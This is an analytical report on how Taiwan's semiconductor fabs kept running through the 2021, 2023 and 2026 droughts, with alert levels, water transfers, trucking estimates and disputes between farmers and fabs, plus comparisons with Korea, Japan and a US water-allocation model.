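TSMC's Taiwanese fabs took in about 361,000 tonnes of water a day in 2025, of which 299,000 was tap water and 62,000 reclaimed. By 2028 the city plants in Tainan, TSMC's own plant and Qiaotou could supply up to 143,500 tonnes of reclaimed water a day, equal to 40% of the 2025 intake. If TSMC's intake grows 9% a year, as its tap water use has since 2021, the share in 2028 would be closer to 30%, and less if other factories take some of the water. The 136,000 tonnes a day of desalinated water would bring the total to about 60%, but only once the Hsinchu and Tainan plants are both working, and not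 in summer.

Tainan is the best covered. Its planned reclaimed supply for 2031 is about 166,000 tonnes a day, against the 182,000 TSMC used there in 2025. Hsinchu has the greatest need, because TSMC takes the largest share of the regional supply there. TSMC has only recently signed up for reclaimed water from a plant at the Hsinchu science park. The 2021 plan had expected that plant to supply 20,000 tonnes a day from 2024. Neither the desalination plant nor the Shimen pipeline is due before 2028. Until then, apart from any trial output, a dry winter would leave the Hsinchu fabs relying on the existing pipelines and on how much rain had fallen in Taoyuan.

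## Keeping fabs running through Taiwan's droughts of 2021, 2023 and 2026

Taiwan's chipmakers have reported no lost output from three droughts since 2020. In the first, some of the main reservoirs fell to 1–3% of capacity before the rain came. The other two droughts were milder, and the authorities asked less of the fabs each time.

### The alert levels

The Water Resources Agency sets a separate alert for each of 18 supply zones, so Hsinchu can be short of water while Taipei has plenty. Officials compare reservoir storage, river flow, groundwater and possible transfers with expected demand over about the next three months. The water utility must announce new restrictions a week before they start. These rules come from the economics ministry's drought plan, *旱災災害防救業務計畫* (2022), which treats a drought as starting at the yellow alert. Some sources count five alert colours instead of four because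 they include blue, which means normal supply (Taipei Times, 2024).

| Level | Homes | Large users | Science parks in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: warning | Appeals to save water | Voluntary savings | 5% in Hsinchu in 2023, 7% in Taichung in 2026 |
| Yellow: lower pressure | Weaker pressure at night | Public bodies stop running fountains and washing buildings | 7%, voluntary |
| Orange: reduced supply | Lower pressure, sometimes all day | Cuts for anyone using more than 1,000 tonnes a month | 7% to 15% in 2021, 10% in 2023 |
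| Red: rationing | Water off by district, two days a week in 2021 | Cuts or shutoffs | 15% in 2021, without shutoffs |

The last entry in the table matters most to fabs. A fab's storage tanks hold only hours of supply, so a two-day shutoff would stop production. The drought plan lets officials reduce the flow to a science park instead of shutting it off, if the park has dedicated pipes. They first did this in 2021.

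A percentage cut may also apply to a whole park. In September 2020 the ministry asked each park to save 5% of its total water use, which would let fabs that could save more make up for those that could save less.

### The drought of 2020–21

The drought began in the summer of 2020. No typhoon made landfall that year, and from June to September the catchments of western Taiwan's reservoirs received only 20% to 60% of their usual rain. The agency began contingency planning in July, and the government opened a national emergency centre in October.

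Over the twelve months to May 2021, the west received about a third of its normal rain, which the ministry calls the lowest in a century. The agency had earlier described the water shortage, then still under way, as the worst in 56 years, according to Taipei Times. The ministry was ranking a full year's rainfall, so the two rankings are not directly comparable.

Officials increased the cuts to industry in steps:

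| Date | Hsinchu | Taichung | Tainan |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 25 February 2021 | 11% | 11% | 7% |
| 6 April | 11% | 15% | 7% |
| Mid-April | 13% | 15% | 11% |
| Later in the spring | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The February figures come from Taiwan News and the mid-April ones from Taipei Times (2021). The last row is based on a notice from Crisis24, a security-alert service, which reported a 15% industrial cut in both orange and red areas. By then a fab in Hsinchu, under an orange alert, faced the same cut as one in Taichung, under a red one. The ministry says industry's savings peaked at 17%.

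The government announced the red alert on 24 March, its first in six years. The South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip makers' water supplies cut as drought threatens island's reserves* reported a 15% cut in water supplies from 6 April for companies in two Taichung science parks. TSMC and Micron have fabs in the city. Homes in Taichung, Miaoli and northern Changhua lost their water for two days a week. Most of central Taichung had no water on Tuesdays and Wednesdays, and districts nearer the coast had none on Thursdays and Fridays.

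The supply was off two days a week, or 29% of the time, but households could fill tanks beforehand, so they probably saved less than 29% of their water. The utility had learned from Taoyuan's rationing in 2015, when some homes waited more than 80 hours for their supply to return. In 2021 it restored water to over 90% of customers by 6 a.m. on the day the supply came back on.

Crisis24 also listed the Zhunan science park in Miaoli among the places due to lose water on Tuesdays and Wednesdays. That seems to conflict with the ministry's statement that parks had reduced supply instead of shutoffs. But that exception covered only parks with dedicated pipes, and Crisis24 may have meant the area's ordinary mains.

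### Where the extra water came from in 2021

Hsinchu, which has TSMC's headquarters and several of its fabs, depended on water from further north. The agency sent more water from the Feitsui reservoir, near Taipei, to areas that normally rely on the Shimen reservoir in Taoyuan. This left more water in Shimen, and a new pipeline carried some of it south to Hsinchu. After the pipeline was finished in February 2021, the flow to Hsinchu rose from 200,000 to 225,000 tonnes a day. AmCham Taiwan's *Water Shortage Threatens Taiwan's Tech Industry Development* gives the flow as just over 20,000 tonnes, probably because a digit is missing. According to the same article, the two Baoshan reservoirs that supply the science park would already have been dry without the pipeline, emergency wells and a desalination plant.

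The desalination plant produced 13,000 tonnes a day, about a seventeenth of the pipeline's flow. Contractors assembled it from container-sized units in less than 100 days. A second emergency plant in Taichung added 15,000 tonnes a day.

By the end of the drought, the public system had 328 drought wells across the island that could pump 642,000 tonnes a day, up from 115 wells and 200,000 tonnes at the start. The utility also treated up to 100,000 tonnes a day of groundwater that builders were pumping out of nine foundation pits, mostly or entirely in Taichung.

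The ministry says that its two emergency programmes added 1.66 million tonnes of water a day, including 780,000 tonnes from the first programme. One measure in the first programme made 425,000 tonnes a day of treated sewage available for uses such as watering parks, washing streets and industrial cooling. The total appears to include that water. If so, more than half of the first programme's gain never entered the drinking-water mains.

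Farming was the largest source of flexibility. The government stopped irrigation in much of the west for the first rice crop of 2021. In all, the agency counts 1.3 billion tonnes of water saved or moved over the twelve months, about 6.5 times the capacity of the Shimen reservoir.

### Trucks and company measures in 2021

TSMC was trucking in water by the spring, and Taiwan's second-largest foundry, United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC), bought trucks too. Local media reported that TSMC was buying 100 trucks. The economics minister said she was unsure of the number but believed the purchase was part of TSMC's contingency plan.

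Reports disagree about where the water came from. Taipei Times wrote that TSMC carried it from reservoirs in the north to fabs in the south. Barrett (2021), in *Taiwan's drought is exposing just how much water chipmakers like TSMC use*, wrote that it came from the "greener south side" of the island. The first account is more plausible, since Tainan, in the south, was on orange alert and the Taipei area had water to spare.

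In statements from February to May, TSMC said that the drought had not affected production, and the ministry later reported that production at the parks had continued without interruption. Asia Business Daily's *'Worst Drought in 100 Years Strikes Again'*, however, says that the 2021 drought threw the world's chip markets into chaos. Barrett attributes that year's severe chip shortage to rising demand. The drought was an additional risk.

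Almost no rain fell on the reservoir catchments until 29 May. By then, the fabs in Taichung had worked under a 15% water cut for nearly eight weeks.

### The drought of 2023

When the ministry announced new water restrictions in February 2023, no typhoon had made landfall in Taiwan for 1,272 days (Taipei Times, 2023). That gap had begun in August 2019 and also covered the previous drought, but this time the south ran short of water.

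The main dates were:

- **1 March:** Tainan went to orange, and industrial users of 1,000 tonnes a month or more had to cut their use by 10%. The rule covered science parks, and the ministry said it would lock the water meters of companies that did not comply. Chiayi went to yellow.
- **Early March:** Kaohsiung went from green to yellow, as Taipei Times (2023) reported.
- **31 March:** Kaohsiung went to orange, with the same 10% cut for industry (Taipei Times (2023)).
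- **13 April:** Hsinchu went to yellow, and its industrial savings target rose from 5% to 7%, according to the water utility's notice, 台灣自來水公司's *降雨偏少 新竹地區自 4 月 13 日起水情燈號由綠燈轉為黃燈* (2023).

The location of the cut mattered more than its size because TSMC makes most of its 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre chips in Tainan. It had started volume production of 3-nanometre chips only a few months earlier. Asia Business Daily reported that Taiwan's five major reservoirs were 32% full on average in mid-March.

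TSMC said it was following a phased emergency plan that included using less water and recycling more wastewater. UMC had started its own plan in Tainan in January, before the government asked. The ministry planned to supply the south with another 136,000 tonnes of water a day until the end of April by drilling wells, treating more water and redirecting supplies from other regions.

TSMC's campus in Tainan took up to 99,000 tonnes of water a day, so a 10% cut came to 9,900 tonnes. The company's new reclaimed water plant there, with an initial capacity of 10,000 tonnes a day, could have covered the whole cut.

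Forecasters expected the drought to ease around May, and the summer rains ended it. TSMC and UMC reported no lost production.

### The drought of 2026

Hsinchu had very little rain from November 2025. The agency raised its alert to yellow on 12 March 2026 and lowered water pressure at night. It planned to bring in 175,000 tonnes of water a day from Shimen and 55,000 from the Yongheshan reservoir in Miaoli, according to Taipei Times (2026). The combined transfers later reached 232,000 tonnes a day.

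On 24 March, Tseng and Lee (2026) reported in *WRA raises Taichung water alert to green; Hsinchu remains at yellow* that the Liyutan reservoir, which supplies Taichung, was about 30% full and that science parks in Taichung and Hsinchu were voluntarily using 7% less water. Culpium reported that Hsinchu's Second Baoshan reservoir was less than 22% full by about the start of April.

TSMC switched to disposable plastic cutlery in its canteens, closed a swimming pool and limited the use of gym showers. Its fabs also discharged less water and recycled more. Culpium judged that the canteen and similar measures would make little difference to the company's total water use and were partly about being a good corporate citizen. TSMC said it did not expect a substantial effect on its operations, though by about May its chief executive was wondering whether to use water trucks.

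### Conflicting rainfall figures for 2026

Published figures for the dry winter of 2025–26 range from a quarter below normal to more than 90% down. They differ mostly because they cover different regions and use different baselines.

| Area | Period | Reported rainfall | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsinchu | Each month from November | 20% to 30% | Long-run average |
| The north, including Hsinchu | Five months to March | About 25% below | Long-run average |
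| Reservoirs south of a line from Hsinchu to Yilan | Winter | 7% to 37% | The previous winter |
| Baoshan, Second Baoshan and Liyutan reservoirs | Winter | 60% to 80% | The 2021 drought |
| Western Taiwan | Winter | Lowest in 75 years | Earlier winters |

The first two rows conflict. Hsinchu's county government said that rainfall was 20% to 30% *of* average, while Culpium wrote that it was 25% *below* average. Culpium's figure is probably a slip, because 25% is the middle of the county's range and a shortfall of a quarter would hardly set a 75-year record. The two figures could both be right, though, because Culpium's covers a wider region and the far north of Taiwan is wet in winter. The county's figure is the better one for Hsinchu.

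The third row, from the Taipei Times, uses a single earlier winter as its baseline, so its figure would look worse if that winter had been wet. The fourth row is surprising because it means less rain fell on these reservoirs than in the 2021 drought, yet the shortage was much milder.

Almost 80% of Taiwan's rain falls from May to October. If the other six months brought only a quarter of their usual rain, the island would lose roughly 15% of a normal year's total. In 2020–21 the west lost about two thirds of a year's rain because the wet season had already failed. A record dry winter after a summer with reasonable rain is therefore much less dangerous to fabs than a summer without typhoons.

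### The recovery in 2026

Spring rain ended the drought in Kaohsiung, and the two main reservoirs serving Tainan stayed at least a third fuller than in 2021 and 2023, according to the Taipei Times. Relief came later in the north and centre. On 11 June the agency said the public supply should be stable through September, though reservoirs held only about one month of safe storage, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's water supply stable through September* (2026).

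The ministry activated a flood response team on 8 June, and by the 11th the rain had flooded 27 places. The agency expected the rain of 4 to 15 June to bring about 590 million tonnes of water into the main reservoirs, of which 450 million had already arrived by the 15th (Focus Taiwan's *台湾全土のダムに6億トン近く流入の見込み 南部主要ダムの貯水率回復* (2026)). The expected total was more than half of the roughly 1.1 billion tonnes that the agency's saving and transfer measures, most of them in place since June 2025, had preserved.

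### How many trucks would replace a 15% cut

Barrett quotes an estimate that an average fab uses 20,000 tonnes of water a day. The table applies a 15% cut to that fab and to TSMC's Tainan campus, and assumes each truck carries 20 tonnes.

| Site | Daily intake | 15% of it | Truck trips a day | One truck every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fab | 20,000 tonnes | 3,000 tonnes | 150 | 10 minutes |
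| TSMC's Tainan campus, 2023 | 99,000 tonnes | 14,850 tonnes | 743 | 2 minutes |
| The same campus, tap water only, 2025 | 120,000 tonnes | 18,000 tonnes | 900 | 1.6 minutes |

If the fabs saved 7% of their water and trucked in the other 8%, the average fab would need 80 truck trips a day, and the Tainan campus would need 396 at its 2023 intake.

A single fab could manage with trucked water, but a campus would struggle, because the trucks also need somewhere to unload. If each took 20 minutes to unload, 743 trips a day would keep more than ten bays busy around the clock. The 100 trucks that TSMC reportedly bought could deliver 8,000 tonnes a day if each made four trips, which is a little over half of the Tainan shortfall. Trucks coming from the north would make fewer trips.

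The water also has to come from outside the restricted supply. Mario Morales, an analyst at IDC, told AmCham Taiwan in 2021 that chipmakers would find water even if they had to import it from Korea or Malaysia. Cost probably would not stop them, but they can use only as much water as trucks and ships can deliver each day.

### What kept the fabs running

| | 2020–21 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
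| Main chip sites affected | Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan | Tainan, Kaohsiung | Hsinchu, Taichung |
| Lowest reported storage | 1% to 3% at some main reservoirs | 32% average at five major reservoirs | Below 22% at Second Baoshan |
| Highest alert reported at a chip site | Red | Orange | Yellow |
| Largest cut or saving by industry | 17% | 10% | 7% |
| Water trucks at TSMC | Used | None reported | Considered |
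| What ended it | Rain from the end of May | Summer rain | Spring rain, then heavy rain in June |

The fabs' own savings made little difference to the regional supply. If TSMC's Taiwanese fabs had cut their tap water use by 15% for all of 2021, they would have saved 11 million tonnes, less than 1% of the 1.3 billion tonnes that the agency counts as saved or moved. Saving water did help the fabs themselves, because they had to truck in less.

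In Hsinchu, water transfers mattered most. At their 2025 intake, TSMC's Hsinchu fabs could save about 7,000 tonnes a day by cutting 7%, and the transfers in 2026 supplied more than 30 times that amount each day. The Second Baoshan reservoir holds roughly 30 million tonnes when full. If the rivers had supplied nothing, the reservoir at 22% full could have met the region's normal demand for about ten days without the transfers and about 15 days with them. The actual margin was longer because rivers keep flowing in a drought.

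Stopping irrigation was the most important measure in 2021. Farming takes about 70% of Taiwan's water and all of industry about 10%, according to AmCham Taiwan, so stopping irrigation frees far more water than any cut to factories. The government did not need to do this in 2026. Kaohsiung, Chiayi and Tainan received irrigation water for the first rice crop, and the authorities expected to finish deliveries in the north and centre by the end of June. Irrigation water, their largest reserve, was therefore still available to divert when the rain came.

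Rain ended all three droughts. In 2021 emergency measures made the water last until the rain came, but with reservoirs at 1% to 3% of capacity, it probably would not have lasted much longer.

### A longer drought

The record shows that fabs can keep working for about two months with 15% less mains water if the government gives them priority over homes and farms. It doesn't show whether they could keep working through a 30% cut, or a 15% cut that lasts six months. A fab can run down its tanks, postpone maintenance that needs water and truck in water for a few weeks, but not indefinitely.

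The evidence on output also comes from organisations with a reason to be reassuring. TSMC wanted to keep its customers calm, and the ministry was reviewing its own performance. A large production loss would have been hard to hide, because TSMC's customers would have received fewer chips, but the statements do not rule out higher costs or small losses at lesser-known firms.

In 2026 the agency said that industry could save at most 7% without harming production, which seems to conflict with the 15% and 17% cuts of 2021. Fabs probably replaced part of the earlier cuts with trucked water, so their use fell by less than their mains supply did. If so, 7% is a better guide to how much fabs can save on their own, and they would need another source of water to cover any larger cut.

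TSMC's Taiwanese fabs take much more tap water than they did in 2021, so a 15% cut now means about 45,000 tonnes a day instead of 31,000. Some of the sources used in 2021 may also be unavailable in the next drought. The water from building sites, for example, depended on which foundations were under construction at the time.

Other conditions have improved. The ministry planned to keep as many of the emergency wells and other new sources as possible for backup, and Taichung used its drought wells again in 2026. Ten of the 16 main pipelines planned to move water between regions were finished by June 2026. Tainan's fabs now get a third of their water from reclaimed sources.

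The hardest case would be two failed wet seasons in a row. In 2021 the reservoirs were nearly empty when the rain came at the end of May. If the summer had also been dry, Taiwan would have entered the next winter with little stored water, and the government would already have used one season's irrigation water. Hsinchu would then have depended on how long the Shimen and Feitsui reservoirs could supply Taipei, Taoyuan and the fabs at the same time.

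## Settling conflicts between fabs, farmers and towns

Much of the water that kept Taiwan's towns and fabs supplied in 2021 would otherwise have gone to rice fields. The farmers had little say, because the state controls the irrigation gates. Elsewhere, the people who stand to lose have more power to refuse. A tribe in Arizona can decline to lease its water, and a South Korean city can withhold permission for a pipeline.

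Conflicts over water can affect chip supply by delaying a new fab or making the next emergency water transfer harder to arrange. SEMI ranks flooding and reputational harm, which includes conflicts with local communities over water, as the chip industry's most serious water risks.

| Method | Example | Who decides | Who gets paid | Who usually gets nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered fallowing | Taiwan, 2020–21 | The government | Farmers on the affected land | Rice mills, machinery contractors, some tenants |
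| Negotiated lease | Ak-Chin water for Anthem, Arizona | The holder of the right and the buyer | The holder | Farm workers, and neighbours who relied on the farm's runoff |
| Payment to a host town | Yeoju, South Korea | The town and the company, under government pressure | The town | People outside its boundary |
| Recharge duty | Kumamoto, Japan | The prefecture sets the duty, and farmers choose whether to join | Farmers who flood their fields | Farmers whose land is in the wrong place |
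| Permit fight or lawsuit | Nevada's case over the Colorado River | An official or a judge | Nobody, unless a settlement follows | Anyone with no permit to withhold and no right to sue |

Leases come closest to an ordinary sale. Roza, an irrigation district in Washington State, leased 4,217 acre-feet of senior water in 2026 to get its farms through a dry year, according to PNW Ag Network (2026). That is about 5.2 million tonnes, or four fifths of what TSMC's first Arizona fab needs in a year. The price of a lease has to suit the seller because either side can refuse the deal, an option Taiwan's farmers have not had.

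### Why Taiwan keeps turning to its farms

Taiwan's reservoirs are too small to carry much water from one year to the next. Chang Yen-ming, a former director of the Water Resources Agency, wrote in the Taipei Times that the 95 reservoirs together hold less than 2 billion tonnes, while the island used more than 7 billion in 2019. A full Shimen reservoir would last about three and a half months. The smaller Baoshan reservoir, which helps supply Hsinchu's fabs, has to fill and empty almost seven times a year.

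Taiwan's government was stopping irrigation in some years long before anyone made AI accelerators. It did so for the first rice crop in seven of the 17 years from 2002 to 2018, according to *109年水資源競用區耕作制度轉型方案* (2020), a set of slides from Taiwan's Agriculture and Food Agency. The area affected ranged from 1,175 hectares in 2018 to 65,385 in 2004. The stoppages included Hsinchu's farms in five of those years.

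In late 2020 the government suspended irrigation on 19,000 hectares in Taoyuan, Hsinchu and Miaoli. More suspensions followed, and Eco-Business' *Thirsty tech* reports that about 74,000 hectares went without irrigation in 2021, more than in any year on the official list. That total probably includes the first 19,000.

The slides describe a gentler alternative. The agency picked five irrigation areas where farms compete with cities and factories for water, including one in Hsinchu, and set the order in which districts would take turns. When a district's turn came, its farmers could choose whether to join. Those who gave up rice and planted a cover crop, or just ploughed, got NT$76,000 to NT$87,000 a hectare. Those who switched to another crop got NT$30,000 to NT$90,000 a hectare, depending on the crop.

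A voluntary rotation works only if enough farmers join, and in a bad drought the government has acted without waiting to see whether they would. By the spring of 2023, rice farmers in southern Taiwan were being paid not to plant for the third straight year, according to WYSU's *Epic drought in Taiwan pits farmers against high-tech factories for water*, an NPR report.

### The 2026 protest near Hsinchu

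In 2026 the government did not stop irrigation across whole regions, as it had in 2021, but it came close around the Toucian River. The river's upper reaches also feed the Baoshan reservoirs. Events moved quickly:

- **23 February:** Taiwan's Irrigation Agency announced drought measures for areas south of Hsinchu.
- **8 March:** Some farmers moved their rice seedlings into the fields.
- **17 March:** Officials met farmers to explain a new water-saving project.
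- **18 March:** The irrigation gates closed.
- **20 March:** The project began on more than 4,000 hectares, to run until 20 July. Only farmers who had planted before this date could claim the subsidy of NT$160,000 a hectare.
- **31 March:** Applications closed.

The week after the gates closed, farmers from Hsinchu County took withering seedlings to the agriculture ministry in Taipei. The Taipei Times reported that they mainly objected to officials shutting the gates by force a day after telling them about the plan. Hsu Chung-kuang, a farmer and member of the Society of Wilderness, a conservation group, blamed excessive economic development as well as the climate. He accused the ministries of "dressing up water suspension as a systemic water saving plan".

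Chen Yan-yuan, the Irrigation Agency's deputy head, replied that the project was a trial of how rice grows when water is extremely short, not a suspension, so the crop had to be in the ground and farmers had to keep tending it. The agency had chosen the Toucian basin because it has no outside source of water that could spoil the results. Chen called the timing of the gate closure a coincidence, since the county was already rotating its irrigation, three days on and two days off.

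Chen's account of the trial may well be true, but a trial can also be a way to take water in a drought. This one took water from the basin that supplies Hsinchu's fabs, a week after the city's alert went to yellow. The point about rotation doesn't help the farmers much either, because a two-day pause starting on 18 March would have ended just as the project started on the 20th.

Accounts of the rotation also differ. An earlier Taipei Times report described it as three days on and three days off, saving up to 30% of the water. It also said that tankers and drought wells were serving fields at the far ends of the canals, and that some paddies in Hsinchu and Miaoli had not yet been planted. A farmer who delayed planting because water was scarce could therefore have missed the cut-off for the subsidy.

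Taking part was voluntary, but a farmer who refused the money would probably have lost the water anyway, because a canal gate serves all the fields below it. According to *115年4月份重要措施* (2026), the ministry's log of that month's measures, the ministry announced on 15 April, after applications had closed, that land receiving the payment could not also be covered by rice income insurance for that crop. Farmers who had already bought the insurance had to cancel it. Refusing to pay twice for one lost crop is reasonable, but the rule meant that the NT$160,000 had to cover the whole loss.

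### What the water cost

The implied price of the water is the subsidy per hectare divided by the water each hectare gives up. The subsidy is known, but the amount of water is much harder to estimate. A rice crop in Taiwan typically takes around 10,000 tonnes of irrigation water a hectare, including canal leakage. The upper limit is about 17,500 tonnes a hectare, which assumes that all 1.3 billion tonnes the Water Resources Agency counted as saved or moved in the 2020–21 drought came from the 74,000 hectares.

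| Water freed per hectare | Implied price per tonne | Water from 4,000 hectares, per day |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 tonnes | NT$64 | 82,000 tonnes |
| 5,000 tonnes | NT$32 | 164,000 tonnes |
| 10,000 tonnes | NT$16 | 328,000 tonnes |
| 17,500 tonnes | NT$9 | 574,000 tonnes |

The bottom two rows are hard to believe, given the last column. Hsinchu's whole tap supply is about 660,000 tonnes a day. The fields can't have been due to receive half that much or more, because the river was in a record dry spell and the rotation had already cut their share. The true price was probably NT$30 a tonne or higher, and higher still if only the water saved before the June rains counts.

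Large users in Taiwan have long paid about NT$12 a tonne for tap water. Farm water costs the government NT$30 a tonne or more, over twice what the utility earns from selling it. Desalinated water from the Hsinchu plant is in the same range, at roughly NT$50, but the plant will be available two years later than the fields were.

TSMC had revenue of about NT$3.8 trillion in 2025 and took in 151 million tonnes of water, or roughly NT$25,000 of revenue per tonne. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a report on the environmental risks of AI, estimates the company's 2022 withdrawal at 105 billion litres, or about NT$21,500 of that year's revenue per tonne. That estimate matches TSMC's tap water alone, so the real revenue per tonne was a little lower. If the subsidy roughly replaces what the rice would have earned, a tonne of water on a paddy brings in NT$16 to NT$64. A fab's revenue per tonne is several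 hundred times as much, perhaps more than a thousand.

### What the gap in value leaves out

Economists call a transfer efficient when the winners could compensate the losers in full and still come out ahead. Water is worth so much more in chipmaking than in rice farming that moving it from rice to chips easily meets this test. TSMC could have paid for the entire 2026 scheme, about NT$640 million, with the NT$800 million that, according to Eco-Business, the company set aside for trucking in water in 2021.

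But the comparison exaggerates what a fab loses when it runs short of water, partly because revenue also has to pay for machines, electricity and engineers. The NT$25,000 per tonne is also an average, and the loss from each missing tonne varies. If industry can spare 7% without harming production, as the Water Resources Agency said during the 2026 drought, the first tonnes a fab gives up cause almost no loss of chips. Once its tanks are empty and no water trucks are coming, a missing tonne could reduce revenue by far more than the average. The case for moving farm water is therefore strong when fabs are close to stopping, and much weaker when they could still save more water themselves.

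The efficiency test is also met if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they never do. Under the Water Act, the public water supplier compensates farmers who lose their water, and the 2026 subsidy came through the agriculture ministry. In both cases, the fab keeps paying the ordinary tap price, plus the dry-season fee of up to NT$3 a tonne.

Water users could afford to be charged directly. Spread over all of Hsinchu's tap water for the four months of the scheme, NT$640 million comes to about NT$8 a tonne. At TSMC's average of 10 tonnes a wafer, that is NT$80, or US$2.50, a wafer. If TSMC's Hsinchu fabs paid the whole bill, it would still be only about US$17 a wafer, though that would be too harsh, since the fabs take only about 15% of the region's supply and households benefited too.

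Farmers' consent matters as well as their compensation. They did not set the price, and they could not keep the water by refusing payment. Gene You, a water specialist at National Taiwan University, criticised this way of managing water, telling NPR that the government's attitude to chipmakers amounts to "what you need we will give you". If officials always rank users by revenue per tonne of water, farms will lose, however much they have already given up.

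Some of the losers are not in the calculation at all:

The 2026 subsidy went to people working the land, which in principle favours tenants over owners. But many farm leases in Taiwan are verbal, partly because owners are wary of the protections a written lease gives tenants. Tenants without one may struggle to prove a claim, or may have to share the money with the owner to keep the land.

When the irrigation gates closed, the nurseries and transplanting crews had already done their work, but the people who harvest, dry and mill the rice had not. The payment per hectare goes to the farmer and does not compensate them. After several dry years some of their businesses close, which makes it harder for the farmer to go back to rice.

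Hsu warned that the shut-off would hurt life in local rivers and asked for a guaranteed minimum flow. Water kept out of a canal could stay in the river unless a reservoir takes it. Flooded paddies also let water seep into the ground. Zhang Meixue, who heads a farmers' association in Tainan, told NPR that rice keeps the ground moist and cool.

**Food supply.** Yang Kuanwei, a Tainan tomato farmer, argued in the same report that a country's own food is a form of security. Losing one crop on 4,000 hectares would barely affect the island's rice supply. Losing 74,000 hectares is more serious, especially if it happens year after year and farmers give up. Supporters of the chip industry argue that Taiwan's place in the world's chip supply also provides security, by deterring China. Comparing what fabs and farms earn per tonne of water can't show which security argument is stronger.

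### Yeoju and the SK hynix pipeline

Taiwan's farmers could only protest once the irrigation gates were closed, whereas the South Korean city of Yeoju controlled a permit that SK hynix needed before it could build.

SK hynix's Yongin cluster, which will cost about 120 trillion won, is to draw its water from the Namhan River at Yeoju, whose government decides who may lay pipes along its stretch of the river. SK hynix asked for permission in May 2021, but the city objected. According to K-ERC's *SK hynix's W122tr chip cluster project hits snag over water dispute*, Mayor Lee Choong-woo wanted more compensation before agreeing to underground pipes that would serve another city's factories. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Secures Water Supply for Yongin Cluster* reported that the dispute led to the cancellation of a groundbreaking ceremony.

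The two sides signed a settlement at the National Assembly on 21 November 2022. The trade ministry announced it, according to Daum's *SK hynix reaches settlement in chip cluster dispute*, which suggests how much national pressure the city government faced to settle. The dispute had held up a critical permit for about 18 months. Builders then had to lay a 36.9-kilometre pipeline, which The Asia Business Daily said was due for completion in July 2026.

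Yeoju's permit protected the town at the water's source, but people living next to the construction site had no similar protection. In May 2026, homes in Baegam and Wonsam, two rural districts of Yongin, were short of water because the site was drawing on the same supply. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Yongin City Mobilizes to Resolve Baegam and Wonsam Water Supply Issues*, the city expected relief once SK hynix started using its own reservoir in June, and planned an extra supply branch for Baegam by July. The shortage was brief and was caused by construction, not drought.

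A second Korean dispute concerned land. Since 1979 a protection zone around Pyeongtaek's water source had restricted building on 64 square kilometres of neighbouring Yongin, about a tenth of that city. After eight years of argument, the two cities and other bodies agreed in 2024 to lift the zone for a government-backed chip complex, according to The Asia Business Daily's *64㎢ Area in Cheoin-gu Released by Agreement*. The agreement opened land in Yongin for factories and housing but removed a safeguard for Pyeongtaek's water.

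Companies sometimes give water instead of money. Samsung reports that supply systems it built for farmers in dry rural areas delivered about 190,000 tonnes in the first half of 2025. This helps those farms, but Samsung's Korean campuses discharge nearly as much treated water in little more than a day.

### Kumamoto's recharge agreements

Taiwan pays farmers to keep their fields dry. Around Kumamoto in Japan, water users pay farmers to flood them.

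Rice paddies provide about a third of the water that refills Kumamoto's aquifer. A chipmaker has backed recharge there since 2003, according to the Biodiversity Center of Japan's *Conserving water by recharging groundwater in Kumamoto*. The city's water utility and private companies pay farmers on the middle Shirakawa River to flood temporarily idle fields. Farmers receive ¥11,000 per 1,000 square metres for one month, ¥16,500 for two and ¥22,000 for three, according to GRIPP (2018), a groundwater research partnership.

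This comes to about US$2,000 a hectare for three months' flooding, against roughly US$5,000 for the Hsinchu scheme. If a field soaks up 100 millimetres a day, which is plausible on the porous volcanic soil there, 1,000 square metres would send 3,000 tonnes underground in a month. At ¥11,000 for the month, the water costs less than ¥4, or about three US cents, a tonne. The farmer loses little, because the field can still grow vegetables for the rest of the year. Farmers can also leave the scheme whenever they like, according to AP-PLAT's *Rice fields as natural infrastructure for groundwater recharge*.

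TSMC's subsidiary JASM joined this system in May 2023. It signed its recharge agreement with the prefecture, the town of Kikuyo, a farmers' group and the local groundwater foundation, and it serves the participating farmers' rice in its canteen, according to The Japan Times (2024). JASM had also reduced the groundwater it needed to replace by cutting the first fab's planned use from 13,000 tonnes a day to about 8,500, according to DIGITIMES.

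Farmers' freedom to leave gives them bargaining power but makes recharge less certain. New roads and buildings around the fab cover land that used to soak up rain, and ageing farmers are giving up farming. A researcher at Tokai University, quoted in a report carried by Water Politics, warned that the lost infiltration could become a significant problem alongside the pumping. Even if JASM replaces every tonne it takes, the water table could still fall because of the growth the fab attracts, which an agreement with JASM alone would not cover.

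Residents also worry about water quality. Since August 2023, the prefecture has tested the outfall of the plant that treats the fab's wastewater. Adnkronos' *TSMC Kumamoto Plant Leaves Water Concerns* reports that the tests found a temporary rise in PFAS, to levels well below the American and German targets for drinking water. Publishing such tests means residents don't have to rely only on the company's word.

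### The Virginia Tech model

These settlements were all local. In 2026 Feras Batarseh, Lauren Pincus and Dan Sobien at Virginia Tech published a model meant to help officials plan how to divide water between irrigation and chipmaking across a whole country.

The research team combined data on chip factories, irrigation and water stress in all 50 states. The paper's abstract, quoted in Cardinal News' *Tech Briefs* (2026), lists long-run water stress, drought risk and falling groundwater among the indicators. The team built a causal model, which is designed to estimate what would change if someone acted, for example by adding a fab in Arizona or improving irrigation in the Midwest. An ordinary forecasting model learns which things tend to occur together. Officials can run scenarios with the causal model, which also produces recommendations for each state.

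Virginia Tech's *AI Model Helps Balance Water Needs For Farms And Semiconductor Growth* (2026) describes only general results. More chipmaking in a shared basin such as the Colorado could reduce the water left for irrigation, and more efficient irrigation could make room for fabs. The article does not quantify either effect or report a test of the model against a past drought. Batarseh says making irrigation 10% or 20% more efficient would leave room for industries such as chipmaking.

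That is plausible in volume, since farms use so much more water than fabs. The account's figure of about 70% for agriculture's share of US freshwater withdrawals is too high. Irrigation takes about 40%, though its share of consumption is much larger. Part of the water that leaks from an inefficient field runs back to a river or aquifer, where someone else uses it. Drip irrigation can therefore cut a farm's withdrawal by 20% while saving the basin much less. A fab that then took the full 20% would be taking some of it from farms downstream.

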